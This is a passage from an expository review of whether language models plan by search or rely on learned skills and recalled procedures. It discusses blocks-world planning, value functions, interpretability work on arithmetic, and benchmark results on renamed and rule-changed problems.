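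A lookup table illustrates the difference. The environment in their experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With 25 attempts per goal, there are about 25 bets for each combination, so a table of 50,000 one-bit entries, around 6 kilobytes, can store the right first move for every bet in the proof. A second table of 400 entries lists which action to take in each state to head for each other state. An agent that reads its actions from these two tables performs optimally on every goal in the proof, and an observer could reconstruct the environment from its choices.

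The agent itself can't use this information. Suppose someone asks it to reach state 4 without passing through state 7. The observer could plan such a route with the reconstructed model, but the agent's table has no entry for the request, and the agent has no way to work one out.

The number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table covering *all* of them might be too large to store. This is an argument for a planner, but the theorem does not settle it.

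The goals in the proof are also a poor test of planning. Cifuentes observed that they have no time limit, so after the first move an agent can wander at random and will still get back for every attempt. It only has to get the first decision right, which depends on comparing two probabilities.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider the class of goals in the theorem unnatural. They asked instead how much a policy reveals if it is optimal for one ordinary reward function, which scores each state. If all possible environments are equally likely beforehand, the answer is exactly

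N log₂ M bits,

where N is the number of states and M the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, while a full description of the environment needs 1,900 independent probabilities. The 46 bits are also exactly the space needed to write down one action for each state. The result is therefore the same for a planner and for a list of its answers, and Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form an internal model takes.

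The theorem gives the storage argument some support. Since the policy determines the model, the shortest description of the policy can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the model. A set of learned skills that covers all these goals must therefore hold about as much information about the environment as a planner would need. Adding a planning program of fixed length to that model reproduces the best policy, so for a perfect agent, a model plus a planner is close to the shortest description of the policy. But the shortest program may be far too slow to run, which was Vendrov's objection to Wentworth's argument.

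### How far language models meet the conditions

When a model only writes a reply, its environment is the text itself, and the dynamics are trivial because each new token is added to the end. The text also never returns to an earlier state, so the repeated attempts in the proof are impossible. The theorem is interesting only when the model acts on something that responds, such as a file system, a website or a robot. Even then, some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

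These agents rarely see the full state either. Researchers usually describe language-model agents as acting under partial observation (*Imagine-then-Plan*, 2026). In realistic environments, the full state may be too large to represent faithfully in a single prompt (*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, 2026).

Cifuentes extended the theorem to partial observation and to agents that choose at random, as language models usually do when they sample tokens. Randomness weakens the bound, raising the maximum error from about 0.105 to 0.19 for P = 0.5, depth 51 and d = 0.1. The result also requires d to be below one half, because an agent that knows nothing about the environment can always achieve at least half the best possible success rate by tossing a coin between the two bets.

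The extension to partial observation depends on what the goals refer to. Cifuentes kept goals that refer to the environment's true states, even if the agent can't see them. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent may need to know very little about the environment. For example, if every state looks the same, all policies do equally well on such goals.

Nayebi asked what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. Simple bets on whether something will happen are not enough to recover the agent's probabilities, since it should bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. Nayebi therefore has the agent choose between the bet and each of several lotteries with known odds, and records the odds at which it switches from one to the other. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. A prompt could offer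 a language model the same choices.

Near-optimal performance is harder to establish because d measures an agent against the best possible policy, and for most real tasks nobody knows how well that policy would do. A high score on a set of varied instructions therefore doesn't give a value for d.

The theorem also doesn't show that the information is stored in the weights. Suppose a user invents a board game, explains its rules in the prompt and asks the model to reach various positions. If the model does this nearly perfectly, the procedure will recover the rules, even though they came from the prompt.

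The text language models are trained on gives a more direct reason to expect them to have world knowledge. Zhu notes that this text is full of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the next token can also teach a model how environments behave. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) separates this knowledge from the ability to keep track of a changing state over a long interaction, and treats that ability as the open question.

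Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) brought the theorem closer to practice in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They proved that a competent agent encodes a model of the actions feasible in each state, with no guarantee about other actions. Their proof also allows the agent to miss its standard on some goals. If it falls more than 10 percentage points short of the best policy on at most 5% of goals, then for n = 50 the recovered probabilities are off by more than 0.18 at most 3% of the time. The paper describes the goals as language-conditioned, but in the proof they are still logical formulas.

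They also tested how much a language model's knowledge helps a planner. A search program had to plan how to move three blocks close together on a simulated table, using a language model to predict the result of each action. With four simulations per run, it never found a successful plan. When the language model first listed the feasible actions and the program considered only those, it succeeded after 2.75 simulations on average. These results are averages over only four runs. In a separate test, the program used a perfect simulator instead of the language model's predictions, but it still failed badly when its list of feasible actions was wrong and its search budget was small.

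## Amortized skills: goals mapped straight to learned responses

An agent that looks up its actions in a table does no planning, but something had to work out the entries beforehand. For a neural network, training can do this. Beren Millidge, the researcher whose argument against separate goal modules Belrose and Pope relied on, distinguishes two kinds of optimization by when this work happens.

### Working out an answer, or learning to give one

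*Direct optimization* happens when the problem arrives. The system looks for the best action for the history h and goal g in front of it:

a* = argmax over a of J(a; h, g).

J(a; h, g) scores how well action a serves the goal g, and argmax picks the action with the highest score. A* works this way, and so does a chess program that plays out lines of moves before choosing a move.

*Amortized optimization* happens earlier. Someone collects a data set D of problems with good responses, and training looks for the weights φ that make a network f reproduce those responses as closely as possible:

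φ* = argmin over φ of E[ L(a*, f_φ(h, g)) ].

L measures how far the network's output is from the good response a*, and E averages this over the examples in D. After training, the network answers a new problem in one run, a = f_φ*(h, g). The second formula also contains an optimization, but it is over the network's weights and finishes before any user types a request.

Amortizing computation means spreading it over many uses. Suppose a planner needs a million operations per problem, while a trained network needs a thousand, after training that takes a billion. After about 1,000 problems, the network has used fewer operations in total, including training. This saving underlies Vendrov's objection that running a search takes too much computation.

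Developers of language models use both methods. Given a program that scores replies, a developer can have the model write 16 replies to each request and send only the highest-scoring one. Alternatively, the developer can use the scores to train the model until its first reply tends to score well. The first method takes 16 times as much computation per request, but the developer can improve its results at any time by generating more replies.

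Direct and amortized optimizers also fail in different ways. A chess program given only the rules can reach any standard with enough computing time, while an amortized player has to be trained on millions of games. With unlimited computing power, a direct optimizer would find the best action, but an amortized one would learn to predict perfectly the responses in its data set, including the bad ones. Many strong systems combine the two. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned networks suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search builds on their output. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a similar mixture, but mostly amortized.

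The second formula doesn't restrict how f computes its answer, so training on good responses could produce a network that runs a search, if that were the best way to match them. An *amortized skill* is the narrower case in which the network maps a situation and goal to a response without comparing alternatives.

### One function for many goals

Researchers trained networks to take goals as inputs before instruction-following language models existed. They often started from a value function, which estimates how much reward an agent can expect from each state. An ordinary value function covers only one goal, but Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single network to estimate V(s, g; θ), the value of state s when the goal is g, where θ are the network's weights.

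In their mazes, the agent earns a reward of 1 for entering the goal square, discounted for each step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal three steps away is worth 0.81 and a goal two steps away is worth 0.9. An agent that always steps to the neighbouring square with the highest value will therefore walk to the goal.

The network can estimate values for combinations of state and goal that it never met in training. A one-way corridor with 100 positions shows why. From position s, a goal at a later position g has the value

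0.9^(g − s − 1) = 0.9^(−s) × 0.9^(g − 1).

One factor depends only on the state and the other only on the goal. Two numbers per position, 200 in all, are therefore enough to calculate the values of all 4,950 pairs in which the goal lies ahead. Schaul and colleagues used the same idea in one version of their network, which turns the state and the goal into separate short lists of numbers, then multiplies the lists together.

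After training on a random half of the possible goals in a one-room maze with deadly lava squares, this network gave useful directions to the other half. In a four-room maze, after training only on goals in three rooms, it could direct an agent to goals in the fourth. The second result depended on training that included the fourth room's squares as starting points, and on shared features for states and goals.

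The agent compares the learned values of its neighbouring squares, which already reflect the consequences of each step, and never plans a route. Strictly, this comparison could be called a one-step search, but a network trained to output the action directly would not need even that.

Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, attribute this type of generalization to the network's ability to interpolate between task descriptions. Interpolation can cover a new goal square because it lies among old ones, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the network would handle a request to cross the maze without ever turning left, which does not lie among the tasks it has learned.

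Instruction tuning trains a language model in much the same way, with an instruction in place of the goal square. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model that adapts to examples or instructions in its prompt as an amortized learner. The paper illustrates amortized learning with objects moving on different planets. The laws of motion are the same everywhere, so a network trained on many planets only has to estimate the strength of gravity on a new one. If the prompt shows that an object there falls 20 metres in two seconds, the network can predict that it would fall 45 metres in three.

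An amortized skill can therefore be much more than a stored list of answers, because the weights hold what the tasks have in common and the prompt supplies what differs. This may be enough to produce prompt-retargetability if most requests are variations on closely related tasks. Mittal and colleagues add that it is hard to tell which of a network's activations represent the task and which represent the prediction. They also mention experiments in which networks trained this way came to run a known algorithm, such as gradient descent, but say it is unclear how far those findings apply beyond the setups tested.

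### Reaching far goals after training on near ones

A planner can join short trips into long ones, as in Wentworth's example of reaching Seattle by way of Sacramento. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) proved in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that a skill trained only on short trips can sometimes complete long ones without a planner.

Their policy uses a learned distance d and always takes the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. The distance must obey the triangle inequality,

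d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g),

which means that a detour through w never makes a trip shorter. The distance from s to g may differ from the distance back, as it would on a hill.

Such a policy can take the same action whether its goal is the final destination or a waypoint on the best route there. On the road map, for example, D lies on the best route from A to E, and the signs at A for D and E both point to B. A driver heading for E therefore gains nothing by planning a stop at D first.

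The proof works by doubling. Suppose the policy is optimal for every goal less than 10 km away. A goal 18 km away has a waypoint less than 10 km from the start, and the policy takes the same first step towards both. That step is optimal for the waypoint, so it is also optimal for the goal. The policy is therefore optimal up to 20 km, then up to 40 km, and after seven doublings in total, up to 1,280 km.

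The guarantee requires the policy to be optimal at short range everywhere, since a mistake at one point can spoil every long route through it. It also requires the triangle inequality, which the researchers build into their distance, but nothing makes ordinary language models satisfy it exactly. Myers and colleagues note that in many earlier experiments, adding a planner that chose waypoints made learned policies much better, so those policies lacked the property. The theorem shows that success on long tasks does not prove there is a planner, but it does not show that language models succeed in this way.

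### A rule that reaches every arrangement of blocks

A crude, fixed rule can solve the blocks problem from any start to any goal without comparing plans. It puts every unsettled block on the table, then builds the goal stacks from the bottom up.

The crude rule moves no block more than twice, so its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one. The same is true of the earlier pair of rules, which moves a block straight to its final place whenever possible. Gupta and Nau (1992) show in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* that a computer can write out such a plan in time proportional to the size of the problem.

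They also analyse a better procedure, essentially the earlier pair of rules, and prove that it finds the shortest plan unless the problem contains what they call a deadlock. For example, suppose A is on C and B is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and B on C. Neither A nor B can go to its final place until the other has moved, so one of them has to wait on the table. The shortest plan takes three moves, while the crude rule takes four.

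In this case it doesn't matter which block waits, but in larger problems it can. Gupta and Nau describe a problem with 13 blocks, 12 of them unsettled, and six overlapping deadlocks. Moving a block called J to the table breaks three deadlocks, and no other first move breaks more than two. But the shortest plan takes 15 moves and leaves J where it is until its final place is ready. Every plan that puts J on the table takes at least 16 moves, and the crude rule takes 18.

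Finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which no fast method is known. Gupta and Nau proved this by translating a known hard problem into one about stacking blocks. The original problem is to find the fewest streets to close on a map of one-way streets so that nobody can drive in a circle. In the translation, each circle becomes a deadlock, and choosing streets to close becomes choosing blocks to put on the table.

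Consistently finding the *shortest* plan would therefore be better evidence of search than reaching the goal, so the length of reasoning models' plans is worth checking. Even then, the choice of problems matters. In *Linear time near-optimal planning in the blocks world*, Slaney and Thiebaux (1996) ran several fast rules on large problems, with programs that handled ten thousand blocks in a second. On average, the plans were much closer to the shortest length than the worst case, which is twice as long. Slaney and Thiebaux conjectured that, as problems grow, the simplest rule may do as well on average as an optimal planner. A tester who draws large problems at random could therefore easily mistake a simple rule for a planner, and would do better to pick problems with many interlocking deadlocks. *Blocks World Revisited* (2001) examines how hard and easy problems are distributed.

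### When separate skills don't combine

The crude rule uses the whole goal at once. A model might instead have learned a skill for each part of a goal, such as "put X on Y", and apply the skills one after another. This goes wrong in the running example, where C starts on A, B starts on the table, and the goal has two parts, A on B and B on C. Planning researchers call this case the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, who made it well known.

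Suppose the model has a perfect skill for putting any block on any other. The skill clears whatever is in the way onto the table and then makes the move. If the model starts with A on B, it takes C off A and puts A on B. To put B on C it then has to take A off again, which undoes the first part. If it starts with B on C, it builds a tower of B on C on A, with A at the bottom, and has to take the whole tower apart to reach A. If it applies each skill once, it ends with only one part of the goal in place, whichever order it chooses. If it keeps going until both parts hold, it does get there, but slowly:

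| Approach | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Whole goal, from the bottom up | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

Each skill works on its own, but information about how the skills interact is missing, and the stated goal omits that C must end up on the table. Gupta and Nau show how to fill in such gaps quickly for any blocks problem. Once the goal includes C's place, the rules find the three-move plan without looking ahead. Solving the Sussman anomaly therefore shows that a model takes the whole goal into account, but not that it compares plans.

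Blocks are an easy case because one ordering, from the bottom up, works for every goal. Other areas have their own orderings. A decorator who has to paint a floor and hang a picture on the far wall should hang the picture first, to avoid walking on wet paint. A model that has learned this ordering can apply it without planning. Where it has learned no ordering, it would have to discover the conflict between steps, for instance by predicting how each step affects the next.

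### Two planning abilities that grow at different rates

If language models rely on learned skills, they should do well on familiar kinds of planning steps and poorly where they have to explore. Huang, Zhang and colleagues at Monash University found a pattern of this kind in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (July 2026). They tested 11 models from three families, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion weights, on ACPBench-Hard, a set of 1,040 planning questions from 13 areas, with 130 questions for each of eight tasks.

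Some of the tasks concern a single step or a given plan, such as listing the actions that are possible now, predicting the result of an action or finding the first invalid step in a plan. Others concern everything that could happen, such as finding which facts could ever become true or which actions could ever become possible. Another is to find a landmark, a fact that must hold at some point in every successful plan. In the Sussman anomaly, "nothing is on A" is a landmark because A has to move.

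To find out whether one ability or several lay behind the scores, Huang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing. Each model, under each way of prompting it, has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b. With one ability, the chance of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. With two abilities that are both essential, the chance is a product:

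σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂).

Suppose a model is 2 points above a question's difficulty on one ability and 2 points below on the other. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. If strength on one ability could make up for weakness on the other, the two would cancel and the chance would be 50%.

The product form with two abilities gave the best balance between fit and simplicity. It predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, a modest improvement on the 84.7% for a single ability, and versions with three or four abilities predicted slightly better still. Huang and colleagues call the first ability operational reasoning because it matters most for the step-by-step tasks, and the second structural enumeration because it matters most for the questions about everything that could happen.

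Operational reasoning improved much more with model size than structural enumeration did. In a regression across all the models, the coefficient for the logarithm of model size was +4.34 for operational reasoning and +0.07 for structural enumeration. Having the model reason in writing before it answered raised the first by 1.81 and lowered the second by 0.39. Giving the model files to record visited states and dead ends raised the first by 1.97 and lowered the second by 1.19.

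These figures are estimates of ability, and raw scores can still rise. With written reasoning, the largest Qwen3.5 model correctly answered 57% of the questions about reachable facts, about twice the overall rate for that task. In the statistical model, most gains like this come from operational reasoning, which these questions also require.

The researchers then tried to find out where this model, with 27 billion weights, went wrong. They asked it to write a program that explored the possibilities, and they ran the program for it. In a separate test they gave it a verified list of the facts or actions that could be reached:

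| Task | Written reasoning | Own program | Verified list supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable facts | 56.9% | 35.4% | 70.0% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 22.3% | 52.3% |
| Reachable actions | 6.9% | 7.7% | 10.0% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read an enumeration but can't produce one. The first row supports this. In the second row the list made no real difference, and in the third the model did badly even when given the list, so lack of enumeration can't be the whole explanation. Most of the failed programs described the problem incorrectly and so explored the wrong set of states. The program's enumeration was right on 325 of the 1,040 questions, and its final answer was right on all 325.

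The model can make basic reasoning mistakes. In one question about moving packages by plane, it had to name an action that could never become possible. A correct answer would have been unloading a plane at a place with no airport. The model named a flight between two airports that the plane could have taken immediately, because it misread which places were airports.

At these sizes, the results are evidence against a strong general planner that works by exploring what can be reached, since such a planner would make these questions much easier. They are weaker evidence against planners in general, because a system can find a route to a goal without being able to prove that some other place is unreachable. A* solved the road-map problem without visiting every town. Huang and colleagues avoid calling the second ability "search" because in classical planning the whole activity is search. The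 regression also compares different models, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences in their training.

The study doesn't settle the question for frontier models. The largest model tested has about a hundredth as many weights as Kimi K3. The researchers left out GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the leading commercial systems of the time, partly because of cost, and companies have released stronger ones since. The researchers accept that new abilities might appear at larger scales or with different training. The 325 correct programs also suggest that a model could get past the obstacle by describing a problem accurately in code, running the search on a computer and reading off the answer. That search would take place outside the network.

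### Many small heuristics, or one procedure

Behavioural tests can't show what a skill looks like inside a network. Researchers have looked most closely at arithmetic, where the right answer is always known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced which parts of several language models produce the answers to simple sums. They found a small set of important neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern and raises the probability of answers that fit it. For example, one neuron might respond when a number in the sum falls within a certain range.

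Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the language models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers. For 47 + 36, some neurons might favour answers between 75 and 90 and others answers that end in 3. Only 83 satisfies both. No single neuron computes the sum, and the order in which the heuristics act doesn't matter. Their combined effect explained most of the models' accuracy.

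The votes give every possible answer a score, which a reader could call a form of search, but the scores come from matching patterns in the question. The network doesn't propose 83 and then check whether it equals 47 + 36, as a direct optimizer would.

Later work suggests that arithmetic in language models has more structure than a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with circles. Adding on a circle works like adding hours on a clock. On a dial with 100 marks, turning 36 marks on from 47 gives 83. On a dial with ten marks, turning 6 marks on from 7 gives 3, the last digit of the sum. When the researchers altered the helix inside a model, its answers changed accordingly, and they could describe the activity of individual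 neurons in terms of the helix.

Neurons that look like separate heuristics when examined individually may therefore be parts of a single compact procedure. This gives some support to Wentworth's claim that training finds general pieces, but the piece it found here is a method for adding that compares no candidates and has no goal beyond the sum.

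## Retrieval: recalled answers and recalled procedures

Language models train on text full of solved problems and instructions for solving them, so a model might pursue many prompted goals largely from memory. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, makes the best-known case for this view in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024). He calls language models "n-gram models on steroids", after an older type of program that predicts the next word from the few words before it, and argues that they perform "universal approximate retrieval". Unlike a database, which returns exactly what someone stored in it, a language model rebuilds text word by word, so it mixes its sources freely and may not reproduce any of them exactly.

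Kambhampati sees nothing in how language models are built that would give them principled reasoning, which often requires search. Correct answers don't persuade him otherwise. He gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round, which may once have tested a candidate's reasoning but now mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions.

### Answers and recipes

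Approximate retrieval can mean that a model recalls an *answer*, such as a plan for the same problem or a very similar one, and adjusts the details. It can also mean that the model recalls a *procedure*, such as instructions for a whole class of problems, and carries out the steps on the one in the prompt.

Kambhampati lists both standard recipes and past plans among the knowledge that language models can supply, but he doubts that they can assemble this knowledge into a plan whose steps don't interfere with one another. For some problems, though, a recipe already prevents the interference. The crude rule for the blocks problem does this by moving every unsettled block onto the table before building anything.

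Recalled procedures cover far more goals than recalled answers. For ten blocks, a model would need about a billion stored plans even if it treated the blocks' names as interchangeable, while the crude rule can be stated in one sentence.

A model that recalls a procedure still has to keep track of the blocks as it carries out the steps, and one mistake can spoil the plan. Recalled procedures should therefore fail more often as plans get longer, but work about equally well for common and rare problems. Recalled answers should work for common problems and fail for rare ones.

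### Changing the names

The main test of Kambhampati's thesis keeps a problem's structure but makes its description unfamiliar. Standard planning programs treat names as arbitrary labels, so renaming everything doesn't affect them. In 1998, Drew McDermott introduced scrambled problems to the International Planning Competition, a contest for such programs, to check that the programs didn't depend on one subject area.

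Kambhampati's group applied the test to language models. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, generated 600 problems with three to five blocks, described the legal moves in each prompt and used a program to check the plans. In one scrambled version, they replaced the usual terms with misleading words, so that picking up a block became "attack" and unstacking one became "feast". In another, they used random strings. GPT-4, then the strongest model they tested, solved this many of the 600:

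| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| One example with every state written out | 214 | 54 | not reported |

Feedback helped little with the scrambled problems. The researchers took 50 problems that GPT-4 had failed in each version and sent it error messages from a checking program up to 15 times. It solved 41 of the ordinary problems but only 5 of those with misleading words.

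Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching. The results are strong evidence that GPT-4 had no planner able to work from the rules in the prompt alone. They are weaker evidence of what it was recalling. Names can prompt a model to recall a procedure as well as an answer, and a model that knows the crude rule may not recognize that "feast" calls for it. The study also had 50 people try one problem each, and 39 of them produced a valid plan, but they saw only the ordinary version, so we don't know how many would have succeeded with "attack" and "feast".

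### Changing the rules

Renaming leaves the solution essentially the same. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules as well, so that a recalled answer would be wrong. They altered one assumption in each of 11 tasks that language models did well at. In chess, for example, they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops, then asked models whether an opening was legal.

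Addition in base 9 is the simplest case. Base 9 has no digit 9, so a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 47 + 36 = 83. In base 9, the right-hand column is 7 + 6, which is one nine and four left over, so you write 4 and carry 1, and the answer is 84. A person who understands carrying has to change only one number in the method.

Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 100% of two-digit sums right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When prompted to think step by step, it got 98.2% and 38.6%. To check that the model had understood the instructions, Wu and colleagues asked it for the number after a given one in base 9, and it was right 90% of the time. On the chess task with step-by-step reasoning, its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6% when the knights and bishops were moved, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, although it could always state where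 those pieces now stood.

GPT-4's scores in the other number bases suggest that familiarity mattered more than closeness to base 10. Without step-by-step reasoning, it scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, which are common in computing, but only 38.4% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 but much rarer in text.

These results suggest that the models did more than recall answers. Models that did better under the usual rules mostly did better under the altered ones, and 16 worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's base-9 score to 88.4%. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. A recalled procedure can be more or less general. One that always carries at ten fails in base 9, while one that takes the base as an input still works. GPT-4 seems to have had something between the two.

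### From approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning

Kambhampati's group changed its account when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) describe earlier models as roughly approximate retrievers and o1 as apparently an "approximate reasoner". On the same 600 block-stacking problems, o1-preview solved 97.8% when the problems used ordinary names, 52.8% when they used misleading words and 37.3% when they used a new set of random strings.

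o1-preview still did poorly on longer problems. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 steps. We would expect this pattern from a procedure carried out with occasional slips. On 100 problems with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible but wrote a full plan for 54. A thorough search would have run out of options, whereas following a recipe produces a plan whether or not the goal can be reached.

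Newer models have largely closed the gap between ordinary and scrambled names. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 45 new problems in each of eight areas, including blocks, lifts, deliveries and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The largest blocks problem had 477 blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and no tools. The planning programs had 30 minutes per problem on an ordinary processor. Two of them appear in the table below: LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which won a section of the 2023 planning competition. The figures are the numbers of problems solved out of 360:

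| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro could still have relied on memory if it recognized the puzzles behind the random strings. Corrêa and colleagues read its reasoning text and found that it recognized four of the eight areas from their structure, including blocks and Sokoban, but never the other four. By their figures, scrambling reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in both the recognized areas (from 104 to 97) and the others (from 141 to 134), so recognition explains little of its robustness to scrambling.

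That comparison relies on the model's reasoning text. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) warn against treating such text as showing how a model works in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* A model might use a familiar method without mentioning where the method came from.

Gemini's reasoning text suggests that on the blocks problem it often took every stack apart and rebuilt the goal from nothing, which Corrêa and colleagues call a well-known strategy. This is cruder than the crude rule, which leaves settled blocks alone. The language models did best where the same few actions repeat. Three of them solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while Scorpion Maidu solved 30. In Sokoban, where a bad push can make the puzzle impossible, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. This is roughly what one would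 expect if the models had good procedures for some kinds of problem and not for others.

### Shortest plans without a search

Producing the shortest plan looks like better evidence of search than producing any plan. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether models produce the shortest plans for large blocks problems. Only some blocks, at most one from each starting stack, had to form a new tower. They also disguised the problems as puzzles about rewriting a graph, in which the table became a "root" node, the hand became a "transfer" node and the stacks became chains of linked nodes.

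If picking up a block and putting it down count as separate steps, the shortest plan has

2 × (number of blocks sitting on top of goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

steps. In their smallest combined test, with 50 blocks, the goal was to put one block on another. Seven blocks sat on the first and three on the second, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps.

Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 goal blocks, well beyond the size at which LAMA and a search program that guarantees shortest plans stopped solving them. On the disguised version, it began to fail at about 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150. But across the ordinary goal-block series, it solved only about 58% of the problems, and 21% with the shortest plan.

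A fixed procedure finds the shortest plan for each of these problems without comparing plans. It uncovers each goal block by moving the blocks above it to the table, then stacks the goal blocks in order. Across all the tests, Gemini's successful answers used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan. A search would probably need more tokens per step as the number of options grew, so the steady rate fits a procedure better.

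A harder variant put two goal blocks in each stack. Gemini still solved about 58% of problems, but it found the shortest plan for only 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary. It seems to have had an efficient procedure for the first type of problem and a less efficient one for the second. Bohnet and colleagues interpret the evidence as Gemini simulating an algorithm step by step, but they say they can't rule out that it was repeatedly applying a pattern.

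### Tracing answers back to training documents

A more direct way to study retrieval is to ask which training documents shaped an answer. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this for two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Removing each document and retraining the model would take far too long, so they estimated its effect with an influence function:

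influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is the model's prediction error on document x, and f is the log-probability of the model's answer. The gradient ∇L(x, θ) describes how the error on x changes as the weights change. H measures how sharply the total training error curves around the current weights. The inverse of H converts ∇L into an estimated change in the weights, and ∇f converts that change into an effect on the answer. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

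The study scored 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, for their influence on two language models' answers. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 simple mathematical ones, which covered two-step sums, linear equations and the slope of a line through two points. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

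For mathematical questions, the influential documents tended to explain or demonstrate the method. For example, the slope through (1, 2) and (4, 11) is (11 − 2) / (4 − 1) = 3, and one highly ranked document contained a JavaScript function that did this calculation for any two points. Documents that gave the slope method in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This is good evidence that the models recalled procedures rather than answers.

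Ruis and colleagues mostly found no correlation in how documents influenced different types of mathematical question, so documents that helped with arithmetic did not reliably help with finding slopes. This is also weak evidence against one general procedure, since a single method for all these questions might have produced more overlap, though questions this simple don't need a planner.

The study examined only a sample of the training text, so it would have missed answers in rare documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think it unlikely that the model relied on such documents. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, they found documents in the sample that contained the answers to individual steps, but these were not among the most influential. The study also left out the instruction-tuning data.

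Later work supports the idea that models can learn procedures somewhat separately from facts. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models that first trained on abstract, structured data then learned better from ordinary text, code or mathematics.

Models still recall answers, however. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) reports that reasoning models use recall and reasoning together, with reasoning dominating in larger models, in mathematics and logic, and after reinforcement learning. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) tested whether frontier models reproduce stored measurements of molecules digit by digit. It found significant evidence of recall in 89 of 264 test conditions, but in only 47 when the models reasoned as little as possible. Longer reasoning can therefore help a model remember an answer, so it isn't a sign that the model is working out the answer.

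### A recalled search is still a search

The renaming results are strong evidence that the most capable models are not recalling answers. No stored plan fits a new problem with hundreds of blocks and random names, and AI systems have also proved theorems that nobody had proved before. But the results don't show whether the models are following a recalled procedure or using a planner.

Many textbooks and websites explain A* and print code for it. A model could recall those instructions and apply them to the map of six towns, writing down a score for each town and dropping routes that could not be the shortest. It would still be searching, because it would be comparing candidate routes by an explicit measure of distance. A student who works through A* with a pencil is also searching, even if they learned the method in a lecture the day before. Where a method came from is a separate question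 from what it does, so evidence of retrieval is not evidence against search, or the reverse.

The tests in this section separate some of the possibilities:

| What the model does | New problem, ordinary names | Random names | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls an answer | Fails unless it has seen a close match | Fails | Gives the answer for the old rule |
| Recalls a fixed recipe | Succeeds | Succeeds if it sees that the recipe applies | Succeeds only if the recipe still fits |
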